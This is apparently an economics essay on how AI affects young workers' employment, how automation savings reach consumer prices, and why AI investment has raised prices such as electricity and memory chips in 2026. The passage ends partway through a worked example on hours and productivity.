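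Employment of young people fell most in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. This pattern fits AI as the cause better than it fits high interest rates or remote work, and the difference remains after excluding technology firms or adjusting for either of those factors.

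There are good reasons to be cautious about the 19 per cent figure:

- The gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers allow for how many people in each occupation have degrees. AI may be hitting graduate jobs in particular, or graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.
- Exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they were back to about their 2018–19 position, and have since fallen well below it.
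- The American Community Survey, a large government survey, puts the gap for 2022 to 2024 at about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The payroll data give 13 for the same period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in their summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is causing the changes. The evidence seems strongest for office work, where both data sources show a gap of more than 20 points.

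### The case that little has happened

Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that AI has had no significant effect on the American labour market so far (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, *Fortune*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

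McCrory works for a company that sells AI, though his conclusion contradicts its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned of mass unemployment within a few years. His finding is compatible with the payroll study because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who never got a first job in software doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and if she works in a café she doesn't count as unemployed. Unemployment by occupation therefore detects layoffs well but often misses a fall in hiring.

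The young workers' losses are also too small to change national figures much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall in employment among that 57 per cent removes at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years.

### The November 2026 jobs report

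The latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), show that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The bureau's household survey shows how jobs and unemployment could both fall.

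| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 and over (excluding the armed forces and institutions) | 274.6 million | 275.8 million | +1.2 million |
| Labour force (working or looking for work) | 171.5 million | 170.5 million | −1.0 million |
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million | −0.1 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million | −0.9 million |

The number of people in work fell slightly over the year, so unemployment fell only because fewer people were looking for jobs. If the labour force had kept its share of the population, and the extra people had all been looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5 per cent. Retirement, study, lower immigration and the bureau's regular updates to its population estimates could all have contributed to the decline in the labour force. Discouragement probably explains little of it, since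 only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

The report shows little sign of widespread layoffs. About 1.9 million people had been unemployed for less than five weeks, 623,000 fewer than a year earlier. Hiring is weaker, but the payroll survey still showed an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, but the bureau does not attribute the loss to AI. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent over the year, before adjusting for inflation.

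Each route leaves different traces in the data:

| Route | Where it would show | Reading in 2026 | What that measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | People unemployed for under five weeks | 1.9 million, down 623,000 in a year | Why the job ended; people who retire or quickly find worse-paid work |
| Fewer new hires | Payroll records by age and occupation | 19 per cent gap for ages 22 to 25 | Jobs at firms outside the sample; how much AI is to blame |
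| Shorter hours | Average working week; part-timers who want full-time work | 34.4 hours; 4.5 million people | Cuts confined to a few occupations |
| Slow erosion of pay | Base pay by occupation | Similar trends whatever the exposure to AI | Bonuses, overtime, commissions and share awards |

The ADP study's main figures include only full-time employees, so a move to part-time work looks the same as the loss of a job. Adding part-time and temporary workers gives similar results. Base pay is also a poor measure of income in well-paid office jobs, where bonuses and shares are a large part of income and employers can cut them without lowering salaries.

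Freelancers are the hardest to observe. A translator who loses half her clients to AI was never on a payroll, so payroll data do not show the loss. She still counts as employed in the household survey as long as she does some paid work.

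## How cost savings reach consumer prices, and when

When a company replaces its translator with AI, its costs fall within weeks, but its customers may wait a year or more to benefit and may never get the whole saving. The second premise of the hardship argument, that savings reach consumer prices late, is therefore fairly well supported. Firms' slowness to change their prices explains only part of the delay. New technology can also take years to save much money, and firms often keep some of what they save.

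### From the factory to the shelf

Suppose a factory makes kettles for $16 each, including $8 of labour. It sells them to shops for $20, and the shops charge $30. A new assembly line then cuts the labour cost of each kettle to $3. The table shows what happens to the $5 per kettle that the factory no longer pays its workers.

| Stage | Amount absorbed | Left for the shopper | What can delay or absorb the saving |
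|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and running the machines | $1.00 | $4.00 | Installation, retraining, early breakdowns |
| Licence fee for the software that controls them | $1.00 | $3.00 | A software owner with few rivals |
| The factory's price to shops | $1.00 | $2.00 | Weak competition, long contracts, sticky prices |
| The shop's price | $0.50 | $1.50 | Few shops nearby, sticky prices |
| The official price index | Nothing | $1.50 | Better quality that the index misses |

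The kettle takes over 60 per cent less labour to make, and its shelf price has fallen by 5 per cent, from $30 to $28.50. The factory's total cost per kettle has fallen by $3 and the price by $1.50, so pass-through is one half.

Costs can rise before they fall, because a factory has to pay for the new production line while it is still running the old one. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that AI could push prices up for a while, because it needs expensive engineers, equipment and electricity, and producers have to recover those costs. Many firms may not have much in savings to pass on yet. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reported by AI News (2026), found that AI had changed productivity and employment only modestly over three years.

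The licence fee can absorb most of the saving. If the software owner charged $3.50 per kettle instead of $1, the factory would still save 50 cents per kettle by automating, but shoppers would gain at most that much. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The price of intelligence*, ask how an AI developer should set its price if it cares about society as well as profit. A lower price spreads the efficiency gains more widely, but a developer that mainly wants to protect the labour market should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its product may displace low-income workers. A high fee deters some firms from automating, which limits both job losses and price cuts.

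What the factory does with its remaining $3 depends on its rivals. If they can buy the same machines, one of them will probably cut its price and the others will have to follow. If only the factory has the machines, it can keep its old price, or undercut its rivals by a few cents and take their customers. A two-year fixed-price contract delays any cut until the contract ends.

Large customers can get savings passed on sooner. The accounting and consulting firm PwC cut the price of some services after clients who knew it was using AI asked for their "fair share" of the savings, according to Carrier Management (2025). By July 2025, its head of AI said these cuts had "plateaued". Households rarely have that kind of bargaining power. PwC's clients are also businesses, so shoppers benefit from a cheaper audit or software project only if those clients lower their own prices.

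The last stage affects measured prices more than the prices people pay. If the factory uses its saving to make a kettle that lasts twice as long and still costs $30, buyers are better off, but the price index falls only if statisticians adjust for the better quality. These adjustments are hard for AI services. Highfill and Samuels call for price measures of AI spending that hold quality constant, which the national accounts don't yet have. Better quality also helps someone who has just lost her income less than a lower price would, because it leaves her no extra money for rent.

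### How often firms change their prices

*Five Facts About Prices* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2008) reports that the typical American price lasts 8 to 11 months, excluding temporary sales. Each month, 9 to 12 per cent of consumer prices change. At that rate, a fifth to a third would still be the same a year later. Counting sales roughly doubles the frequency, but a sale ends after a week or two and doesn't usually reflect lower costs.

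Nakamura and Steinsson found that the prices producers charge for finished goods change about as often as consumer prices. A factory may therefore take most of a year to cut its price, and the shop may then take most of a year to cut its own. Firms seem willing to cut prices, since a third of the changes were cuts. When costs in general are rising, a firm can also pass on a saving by raising its price less than it otherwise would.

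Products differ widely around these averages. Fresh food, petrol and air fares change price at least once a month, while many services keep the same price for much longer than a year. *The Role of Industrial Composition in Driving the Frequency of Price Change* matches 51 industries to 613 products and estimates that shifts in what Americans produced between 1947 and 2019 made price changes rarer. Towards the end of the range where prices change least often, the share changing each month fell from 9.2 to 6.9 per cent. AI does mostly office work at present, so many of its savings should first lower the cost of providing services, where prices tend to change slowly.

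AI could also make prices less sticky. Firms increasingly use it to set prices, which lets them respond faster to market changes, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026). Prices respond more to interest rates in industries where AI pricing is more common. Firms don't report whether they use AI to set prices, so the Kansas City Fed estimates it from job advertisements. Faster price changes don't necessarily mean bigger cuts, though, because markups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at others.

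### A simple rule for the delay

Suppose that each quarter a price closes a fixed share, s, of its distance to the level that the new, lower cost implies. After n quarters, the share of the fall still to come is

(1 − s)ⁿ

and half of the fall has arrived after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − s) quarters. If s is a quarter, that takes about 2.4 quarters, or seven months, and nine-tenths of the fall takes about two years.

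A reasonable value for s is 0.25. If 9 per cent of firms change their prices each month, about 25 per cent do so over three months. If each moves straight to its new price, the average price moves about 25 per cent of the way to its new level.

Savings take longer to reach shoppers when a good passes through both a factory and a shop, because the shop is adjusting to a factory price that is still falling. If each firm closes 25 per cent of the remaining gap between its price and the price its costs justify every quarter, the shelf price takes more than five quarters to complete half its fall. The table shows how far the shelf price has dropped after costs fall by enough to justify a 10 per cent cut. In the last column, a single firm sells directly to shoppers and permanently keeps half the saving.

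| Quarters since costs fell | One firm, full pass-through | Factory and shop, full pass-through | One firm, half pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Eventually | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

After a year, prices are 3.7 per cent lower if the saving is still working its way through a factory and a shop, and 3.4 per cent lower if the firm will never pass it on in full. The difference becomes clear only in the second and third years, so it is hard to tell from a study covering a year or two of a new technology whether the rest of the saving is delayed or will never reach consumers.

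A household that spends $1,000 a quarter on these goods should eventually save $100 a quarter. The delay costs it $300 in total if the goods pass through one firm, and $600 if they pass through a factory and a shop. If a single firm keeps half the saving, the household loses $50 every quarter until competitors force the price down, plus $150 from the delay in receiving the other half.

The rule also implies that sticky prices explain little of a long lag. In the example of the dismissed worker, the basket stayed at its old price for two years and then took another five to get 15 per cent cheaper. Sticky prices could explain one or two of those seven years. The rest would have to come from firms adopting the technology at different times and taking years to use it well.

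### What robots and machines did to prices

Studies of earlier automation generally find that it lowered prices, though by how much is uncertain. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour and lowered the prices of the industries' products.

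Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, repeated the analysis without industries such as farming, construction and education, which had almost no robots. The estimated effect on prices fell by nearly half, and its margin of error then included zero. The estimated effect on output per hour also halved. In both versions, prices fell by 0.7 to 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output per hour. That ratio is φ in the formula for industry employment, and at 0.8 an industry gains jobs if its price elasticity of demand is above 1.25. The ratio describes changes over 14 years, so it is a better guide to how far prices eventually fall than to how quickly.

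Even with pass-through that high, the savings were small for the economy as a whole. Bekhtiar and colleagues estimate that robots added about 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would have lowered prices by about 0.2 per cent a year. They also cite two studies of individual firms, one finding that firms may not pass on all their productivity gains and the other that markups rose at firms that used more robots.

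*Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2022) compares prices and wages in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Countries where robot use grew faster had lower prices and lower wages, but the difference in prices was only about three-quarters as large as the difference in wages. Investment in computers and communications equipment had no clear link with prices, even though it went with higher output per hour before 2008. AI is more like computers than robots, so higher productivity from AI might not lower prices much for some time. These are correlations between countries, however, and the financial crisis falls in the middle of the period.

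The most detailed evidence comes from French manufacturing. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, followed firms from 1995 to 2017 and tracked the effects of unusually large investments in industrial equipment. Investments in the top tenth by size nearly tripled the value of a firm's machinery on average. Four years later, the firm's export prices were about 10 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. For investments in the top twentieth, prices were about 10 per cent lower in the year of the investment and about 18 per cent lower after four years, a slower fall than sticky prices alone would suggest.

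To test whether investment caused firms to grow, Aghion and colleagues compared French firms whose foreign machinery suppliers had become more competitive with firms whose suppliers had not. A 10 per cent increase in machinery raised sales and employment by about 3.7 per cent each and profits by 8 to 11 per cent, while hourly wages did not change. Buyers and owners shared the gains, and workers benefited through extra jobs.

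The test did not cover prices, so the price results depend on the timing of investments. They also come from exports, which French shoppers don't buy. The prices that whole industries charged for their output also fell, by 1.1 to 2.0 per cent for each 10 per cent increase in machinery.

Automation clearly raised employment only in industries that faced heavy import competition. Where there was little, the estimated effect was less than half as large and too imprecise to rule out zero. This suggests that lower prices created French jobs mainly by winning customers from foreign producers. If producers everywhere automated at the same time, fewer of those jobs would appear, but shoppers would still get the lower prices.

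### Whether AI has lowered prices

Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, looked for an effect of AI in the American national accounts. They compared 11 industries in the top quarter for AI use with 50 others. The table shows average annual growth in the prices the industries charged.

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries that use AI most | 1.2 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
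| Other industries | 2.2 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| Difference | 1.0 points | 3.3 points |

The price gap between the industries that use AI most and the others widened by 2.3 points a year, with a margin of error of just over 1 point. Prices in the industries that use AI most still rose faster than before, and the gap widened because prices elsewhere rose sharply in the inflation of 2022 and 2023. Materials account for about 5 per cent of the value of output in the industries that use AI most and about 25 per cent in the others, so expensive materials would have produced a similar pattern without any AI. ChatGPT also appeared only at the end of 2022. Highfill and Samuels say that their results don't establish cause.

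Their figures also suggest that a price difference might come from labour costs, which added 1.1 percentage points a year less to prices in the industries that use AI most than past patterns would imply. This happened because pay grew more slowly, labour became a smaller share of costs, or both. If AI is responsible, some of what shoppers save comes at workers' expense.

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, used a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees to compare how AI adopters and other firms changed after 2022. About 11 per cent of the firms were using AI in 2024. Adopters became more productive and more profitable, but the study found no detectable difference in the prices they charged in 2023 and 2024.

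Adopters expected to raise their prices by 0.4 percentage points less over the following year than other firms did. They also expected lower inflation two and four years ahead, but not six months or a year ahead. These expectations are consistent with savings taking years to reach prices, or with firms keeping the savings. The adjustment rule shows that two years of data are not enough to tell which. The survey also defined AI loosely enough to include robotics and cloud computing, and did not record how much each firm used AI.

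Productivity growth puts a rough limit on how much automation can be saving American shoppers. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if automation produced all of that growth and firms immediately passed on all the savings, the basket would become only about 2 per cent cheaper each year than it would otherwise have been. At that pace, it would take about 24 years to reach the 40 per cent cut that the dismissed worker in the earlier example needed to make up for her lost pay in the first year.

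## Which prices fall, which rise, and what displaced households buy

The 24-year estimate assumes that the dismissed worker buys what the average American buys. Someone who has just lost most of her pay spends a larger share of what remains on rent, electricity and other things that automation has done little to make cheaper. The third premise of the hardship argument, that the goods getting cheaper are a small part of what displaced workers buy, is therefore true of many of them, though less so of homeowners with fixed mortgages. In the United States in late 2026, the premise if anything understates the problem, because spending on AI is raising some prices before the technology has visibly lowered any.

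### One price index, two households

Suppose automation makes clothes, furniture, appliances and similar goods 20 per cent cheaper. These goods make up 30 per cent of the average household's spending but only 15 per cent of a poorer household's. The average household saves 6 per cent of its spending (0.30 × 20), and the poorer one saves 3 per cent (0.15 × 20).

If rent and utilities rise 8 per cent over the same period, the average basket still gets cheaper, but the poorer household's basket gets more expensive.

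| | Price change, per cent | Share of average basket | Effect on average basket | Share of poorer basket | Effect on poorer basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated goods | −20 | 30 | −6.0 | 15 | −3.0 |
| Rent and utilities | +8 | 35 | +2.8 | 50 | +4.0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Whole basket | | 100 | −3.2 | 100 | +1.0 |

The average basket gets cheaper unless rent and utilities rise by more than 17 per cent (6 / 0.35). The poorer household's basket gets more expensive once rent and utilities rise by more than 6 per cent (3 / 0.50). If the rise is between those two figures, prices would fall on average but the poorer household would still pay more.

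The consumer price index also gives more weight to the purchases of people who spend a lot, because statisticians weight each item by its share of total spending. A household that spends $120,000 a year counts four times as much as one that spends $30,000. Both can do a little better than the table implies by buying more of whatever has become cheap, but a tenant can't give up part of a flat to do so.

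### What a layoff does to the basket

Many displaced workers weren't poor before they were laid off. Pennsylvania's steelworkers were well paid, and they may have divided their spending much as the average household did. A worker who earns 100 might spend 30 on automated goods, 35 on rent and utilities, and 35 on everything else. If her income drops to 60, rent and utilities still cost 35 until she moves, which leaves 25 for the rest. A new sofa, laptop or car is easiest to put off, so she might cut automated goods to 9 and everything else to 16.

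Automated goods are now 15 per cent of her spending, the same as in the poorer household. When the prices of these goods fall by 20 per cent, she saves 1.8 and her neighbour, who kept his job, saves 6. She also has to wait for some of her saving, since cheaper cars don't help her until she needs a car.

Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages do better, because rising rents don't affect them, but they lose this protection if they move. Wilsoniumite's *AI, Work and the Economy* (2026), a personal website that tracks economic indicators, gives the American mortgage rate as 7.28 per cent in October 2026. A $200,000 loan over 30 years costs about $840 a month at 3 per cent and about $1,370 at 7.28 per cent. An owner who borrowed when rates were low could therefore lose much of the benefit of a new job by moving to take it.

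### Services that need people

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did when the piece was written, while a factory worker makes many times more per hour than one did two generations ago. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or fewer people will become musicians, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol extended the argument to teaching, nursing and other work that is hard to speed up, and economists now call the effect Baumol's cost disease.

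The mechanism follows from a simple approximation: the price of something made mainly by labour is the hourly wage divided by output per hour. If workers earn the same wage in both sectors, the wage cancels out:

price of care / price of goods = output per hour in goods / output per hour in care

If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year in goods and not at all in care, the price of care relative to goods doubles in about 35 years. The table shows an economy where wages double over that time, and a displaced worker whose pay stays the same.

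| | At the start | 35 years later | Displaced worker, 35 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Price of an hour of care | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Price of a manufactured item | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Hours of care that an hour's pay buys | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Items that an hour's pay buys | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most workers in this economy can afford as much care as before and twice as many goods, even though care has doubled in price. The displaced worker can buy only half as much care as she used to, because other people's pay rises have made it more expensive, and goods are no cheaper in dollars.

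The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's idea on American industries in the second half of the twentieth century. Where productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly, prices rose about one point a year faster. Jobs also move towards work that is hard to automate, as Baumol expected. Wilsoniumite calculates that health care and social assistance supplied 107 per cent of net American job growth between August 2024 and August 2026, because government cut jobs and private employers elsewhere added almost none.

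AI can draft contracts, prepare accounts and tutor children, so it could weaken the cost disease by making some services that were hard to automate with earlier machines cheaper. The cost disease also depends on employers having to compete for staff. If many displaced workers retrained for care or cleaning, pay there would fall at first, as in the model in *Too fast to adjust*. Prices would then fall too, so clients would gain at the displaced workers' expense.

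### Land and housing

Wilsoniumite also calculates how much an hour's pay would buy in durable goods, such as cars and appliances, and in shelter. Because both measures use the same wage, comparing them shows how relative prices changed. The price of shelter relative to durable goods rose 4.8-fold between 1964 and 2024.

The price of a home includes both the building and the land under it. Machines could make the building cheaper, but in the United States they have hardly done so. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that the average construction worker produced less in 2020 than in 1970. Machines can't make more land within reach of a city's jobs, and planning rules often limit how many homes builders can put on the land there is.

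When homes are scarce, savings on other goods can end up as rent. In a hypothetical town with a fixed number of homes, cheaper automated goods save the average household 6 per cent of its $5,000 monthly spending, or $300. A poorer household saves 3 per cent of its $2,500, or $75. If the better-off households use a quarter of their savings to compete for nicer homes, rents rise by about $75 a month. The poorer tenant's entire gain then goes to her landlord, and no one has more space.

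Where builders can add homes easily, rents rise less and tenants keep more of what they save on cheaper goods. Rents may fall in a town where a large employer shuts, because people leave. This helps tenants who lost their jobs, but homeowners lose part of the wealth held in their homes just when they need it.

### The measured gap between rich and poor

The economist Xavier Jaravel measured inflation separately for richer and poorer households, using barcode-level records of Americans' shop purchases from 2004 to 2015. Prices rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households, a gap of about 7 per cent over 11 years. He argues that firms brought out more new products for affluent customers because their number was growing, and that the extra competition held down the prices of the products those customers already bought.

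Jaravel's result suggests that firms direct innovation towards customers whose spending is growing. This matters for automation because displaced workers' spending is shrinking. But Jaravel's main data cover the kinds of goods sold in supermarkets and similar shops, so they leave out rent, medical care and most other services.

Earlier research with broader product categories found a less stable pattern. Bart Hobijn and David Lagakos studied American households from 1987 to 2001 and found large differences in inflation between them, but a household with high inflation one year did not usually have it the next. Poor households' costs were the most sensitive to petrol prices. Part of the disagreement comes from the broader categories, because a single price for all coffee hides the fact that expensive brands are getting cheaper relative to basic ones.

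Neither study isolates the effect of automation. Together they support a limited version of the third premise, namely that a cheaper average basket is weak evidence about a poor household's costs, and that relying on it often, though not always, makes the household look better off than it is.

### Free digital services

Search engines, maps, video and the free versions of AI chatbots are the hardest items to fit into this account because they have no price, and so no weight in a price index. When a free online encyclopedia replaces a printed set that cost hundreds of dollars, the index eventually drops the printed set and barely reflects the reader's gain.

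Researchers have tried to measure the gain by asking how much money people would accept to go without a service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median American in their 2017 survey would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. In a smaller experiment in which some participants had to give up Facebook, the median user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

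If these figures counted as income, they would matter most to people with little money, because rich and poor get the same search engine. They would go a long way towards offsetting a lost wage. There are two problems with using them that way:

- A person who wants $17,500 to give up search engines might pay only a few hundred dollars to keep them. Someone without a job could pay less still.
- A worker who had free search before her layoff and still has it afterwards has gained nothing to set against the lost pay. Only new services, or better ones, can narrow the gap.

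A free service lowers a displaced worker's cost of living when it replaces something she would have bought. If a chatbot writes a letter contesting her eviction and she would otherwise have paid a lawyer $200, she is $200 better off. If she could never have afforded the lawyer, the letter may be worth more than $200 to her, but her budget is unchanged. Free AI could therefore improve displaced workers' lives considerably without making it much easier for them to pay their bills.

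### Why AI investment raises prices first

Building a data centre takes power equipment, chips, copper and builders' time. The savings it makes possible come only after it opens, and they reach prices slowly. Until then, its owners bid against other buyers for things whose supply takes years to expand.

The size of the price rise depends on how easily sellers can produce more and other buyers can make do with less. As a rough rule,

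price rise ≈ extra demand / (supply response + response of other buyers)

where each response is the percentage change in quantity for a 1 per cent change in price. If data centres add 3 per cent to demand, suppliers respond by 0.3 and other buyers by 0.2, the price rises by about 6 per cent. Once suppliers have built new factories or power stations and their response is 2, the same extra demand raises the price by only about 1.4 per cent.

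Memory chips fit the first case. Data centres will take about 70 per cent of the world's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors use, according to *人工智能技术红利未至，通胀冲击先行* (杨 and 安, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chipmakers have put their most profitable customers first, and makers of cars and consumer electronics have paid up to 50 per cent more for ordinary memory. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by up to 25 per cent and Microsoft added $100 to $150 to the price of an Xbox. Analysts cited there expect the shortage to last through 2027.

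Electricity has the same problem, but it is developing more slowly. American electricity output had been flat for more than a decade, then grew 2.5 per cent in 2024 and 2.4 per cent in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Household electricity prices rose nearly 7 per cent in 2025, when prices overall rose 2.9 per cent (Fortune, 2026). Utilities also asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases that year, so bills may keep rising for some time after the growth in demand that prompted the requests. Data centres are one cause of the higher prices, along with an ageing grid, extreme weather and more expensive natural gas.

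Software has become more expensive for a different reason. Lichtenberg describes companies using new AI features to justify price increases. Microsoft raised the price of its personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30 per cent in January 2025, and Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks by 45 per cent that August. Goldman Sachs points out that official statistics don't adjust for the extra features, so they count the whole increase as inflation. This is accurate for customers who never use those features.

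Businesses that adopt AI also pay for computing every time they use it. Yang and An cite a model that treats this as an ordinary production cost. In that model, computing costs alone added an estimated 0.18 to 0.41 percentage points to American core inflation, which excludes food and energy, between January 2022 and April 2026.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data-centre investment is pushing interest rates up, and that a fall in housing investment is offsetting the effect for now. Building fewer homes today may mean higher rents in a few years, and rent is the expense displaced tenants can least avoid.

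The boom does create work. Manufacturers, with help from AI investment, added 13,000 jobs in November 2026 and construction firms added 8,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), but laid-off bookkeepers are unlikely to get many of these jobs.

### American prices in late 2026

U.S. consumer prices rose 0.4 per cent in October, after rising 0.6 per cent in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that prices for computers and peripherals rose at an annual rate of 25 per cent over three months, which is equivalent to a total increase of about 5.7 per cent.

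| | Change in October, per cent | If it continued for a year, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| All items except food and energy | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Food | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Energy | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Electricity | 0.9 | 11.4 |
| Computers and peripherals | about 1.9 (three-month average) | 25 |

The last column only puts the figures on a common scale, since one month is a poor guide to a year. A comparison with October 2025 would be better, but a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices that month. Food and energy, which take a larger share of poor households' budgets, rose faster than the index as a whole. Computers were for decades the standard example of technology lowering prices.

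Pay growth has slowed to 3.0 per cent over the year to November, while the latest annual inflation figure, for the year to September, is 3.7 per cent. The periods don't quite match, but the yearly loss in what an hour's work buys appears to have grown from 0.5 per cent in September to about 0.7 per cent. A worker whose pay fell by 40 per cent while prices rose 3.7 per cent could buy about 42 per cent less.

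### How much of the rise comes from AI

In a speech on 10 November, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, estimated that AI accounted for about a quarter of the amount by which core PCE inflation exceeded the Fed's 2 per cent target in the year to September (Ehsan, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Now Drives About a Quarter of America’s Excess Inflation*). She attributed similar shares to tariffs and energy. Core PCE, the Fed's preferred measure of core inflation, excludes energy prices, but they can still affect it because airlines and delivery firms pass on the cost of fuel.

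Bowman thought core PCE inflation had probably reached 3.3 per cent in October. That would be 1.3 points above 2 per cent, and AI, tariffs and energy each account for about 0.3 points of the excess. Other estimates are of similar size.

| Source of estimate | Measure | AI's contribution to annual inflation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | Core PCE | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | Core CPI | 0.1 |
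| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Core PCE | 0.45 |
| Bowman, November 2026 | Core PCE | about 0.3 |

金融界's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026) describes how the October estimate breaks down. Software and accessories contribute about 0.2 points, but Goldman thinks most of that is a measurement problem. Parts for computers and other electronics will add about 0.15 over the coming year, electricity 0.05 to 0.1, and industrial metals about 0.05. Without software, AI's effect on the prices people actually pay is therefore closer to 0.3 points than 0.45.

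Fuel had a larger effect on what households pay overall. The full PCE index rose 3.8 per cent in the year to April. In a May speech, Fed governor Lisa Cook named petrol as the main reason, after the conflict in Iran (Federal Reserve, 2026). In a later speech, *Economic outlook* (2026), Cook judged that price rises from tariffs were mostly over. Bowman's tariff figure is compatible with that, because a price increase stays in the annual rate for twelve months.

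AI therefore can't explain the fall in real pay by itself. Even if it had added half a point to consumer price inflation, inflation without it would have been about 3.2 per cent, still above pay growth of 3.0 per cent. The price effect matters even less to the dismissed worker. An extra 0.45 per cent on the cost of her basket lowers her purchasing power of 60 by about 0.3, while the layoff lowered it by 40.

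Goldman expects AI's contribution to inflation to peak at about 0.5 percentage points at the end of 2026 and shrink to 0.1 by the end of 2027. AI would still be raising prices, but more slowly. If it adds 0.5 per cent to the price level in one year and 0.3 per cent in the next, later savings have to make up 0.8 per cent before AI lowers the cost of living. Fed officials disagree about whether the pressure on prices will fade on its own. Delays in connecting data centres to the grid could prolong it, since Yang and An report that 30 to 50 per cent of planned projects have slipped to 2028.

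### The promise of cheap everything

In 2021 Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero", a line that Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* quotes. He expected this to make goods and services much cheaper. But the price of labour is workers' pay, so his forecast implied lost pay as well as cheaper goods.

In "We're Missing a Key Reason Why Americans Hate AI" (2 October 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI's builders promised very low prices along with mass unemployment, but that almost the opposite has happened so far. Nearly everyone still has a job, and things are getting more expensive (summarised in Neely (2026), *AI was sold as a deflation machine*). Thompson connects this to public hostility towards AI, and notes that the Conference Board's index of consumer confidence had just fallen to its lowest level since 2014.

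Thompson is right about the order of events, but the estimates from Goldman and Bowman suggest that AI accounts for a minority of the recent inflation. Shoppers can't tell how much of a bill comes from data centres and how much from oil or tariffs. The costs of AI are also easier to notice than the savings, because a higher electricity bill arrives every month, while any savings so far are spread across thousands of prices that rose slightly less than they otherwise would have.

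## Spending, debt and central banks when costs fall

Displaced workers could find new jobs quickly, even if savings from automation reach shoppers late, as long as total spending grew fast enough to employ them. The fourth premise of the hardship argument is that new work and new spending do not arrive in time. American evidence suggests that better technology has usually reduced total hours worked for about a year, though economists dispute even this. Whether a large wave of automation would cut hours for longer depends mostly on who spends the money firms save and how central banks respond.

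### Why hours can fall when technology improves

Suppose customers in a small economy spend $1,000 a week on 1,000 items at $1 each, and workers make 10 items an hour, so firms need 100 hours of work a week. Output per hour then rises by 10 per cent, to 11 items.

| | Total spending | Price | Items sold | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
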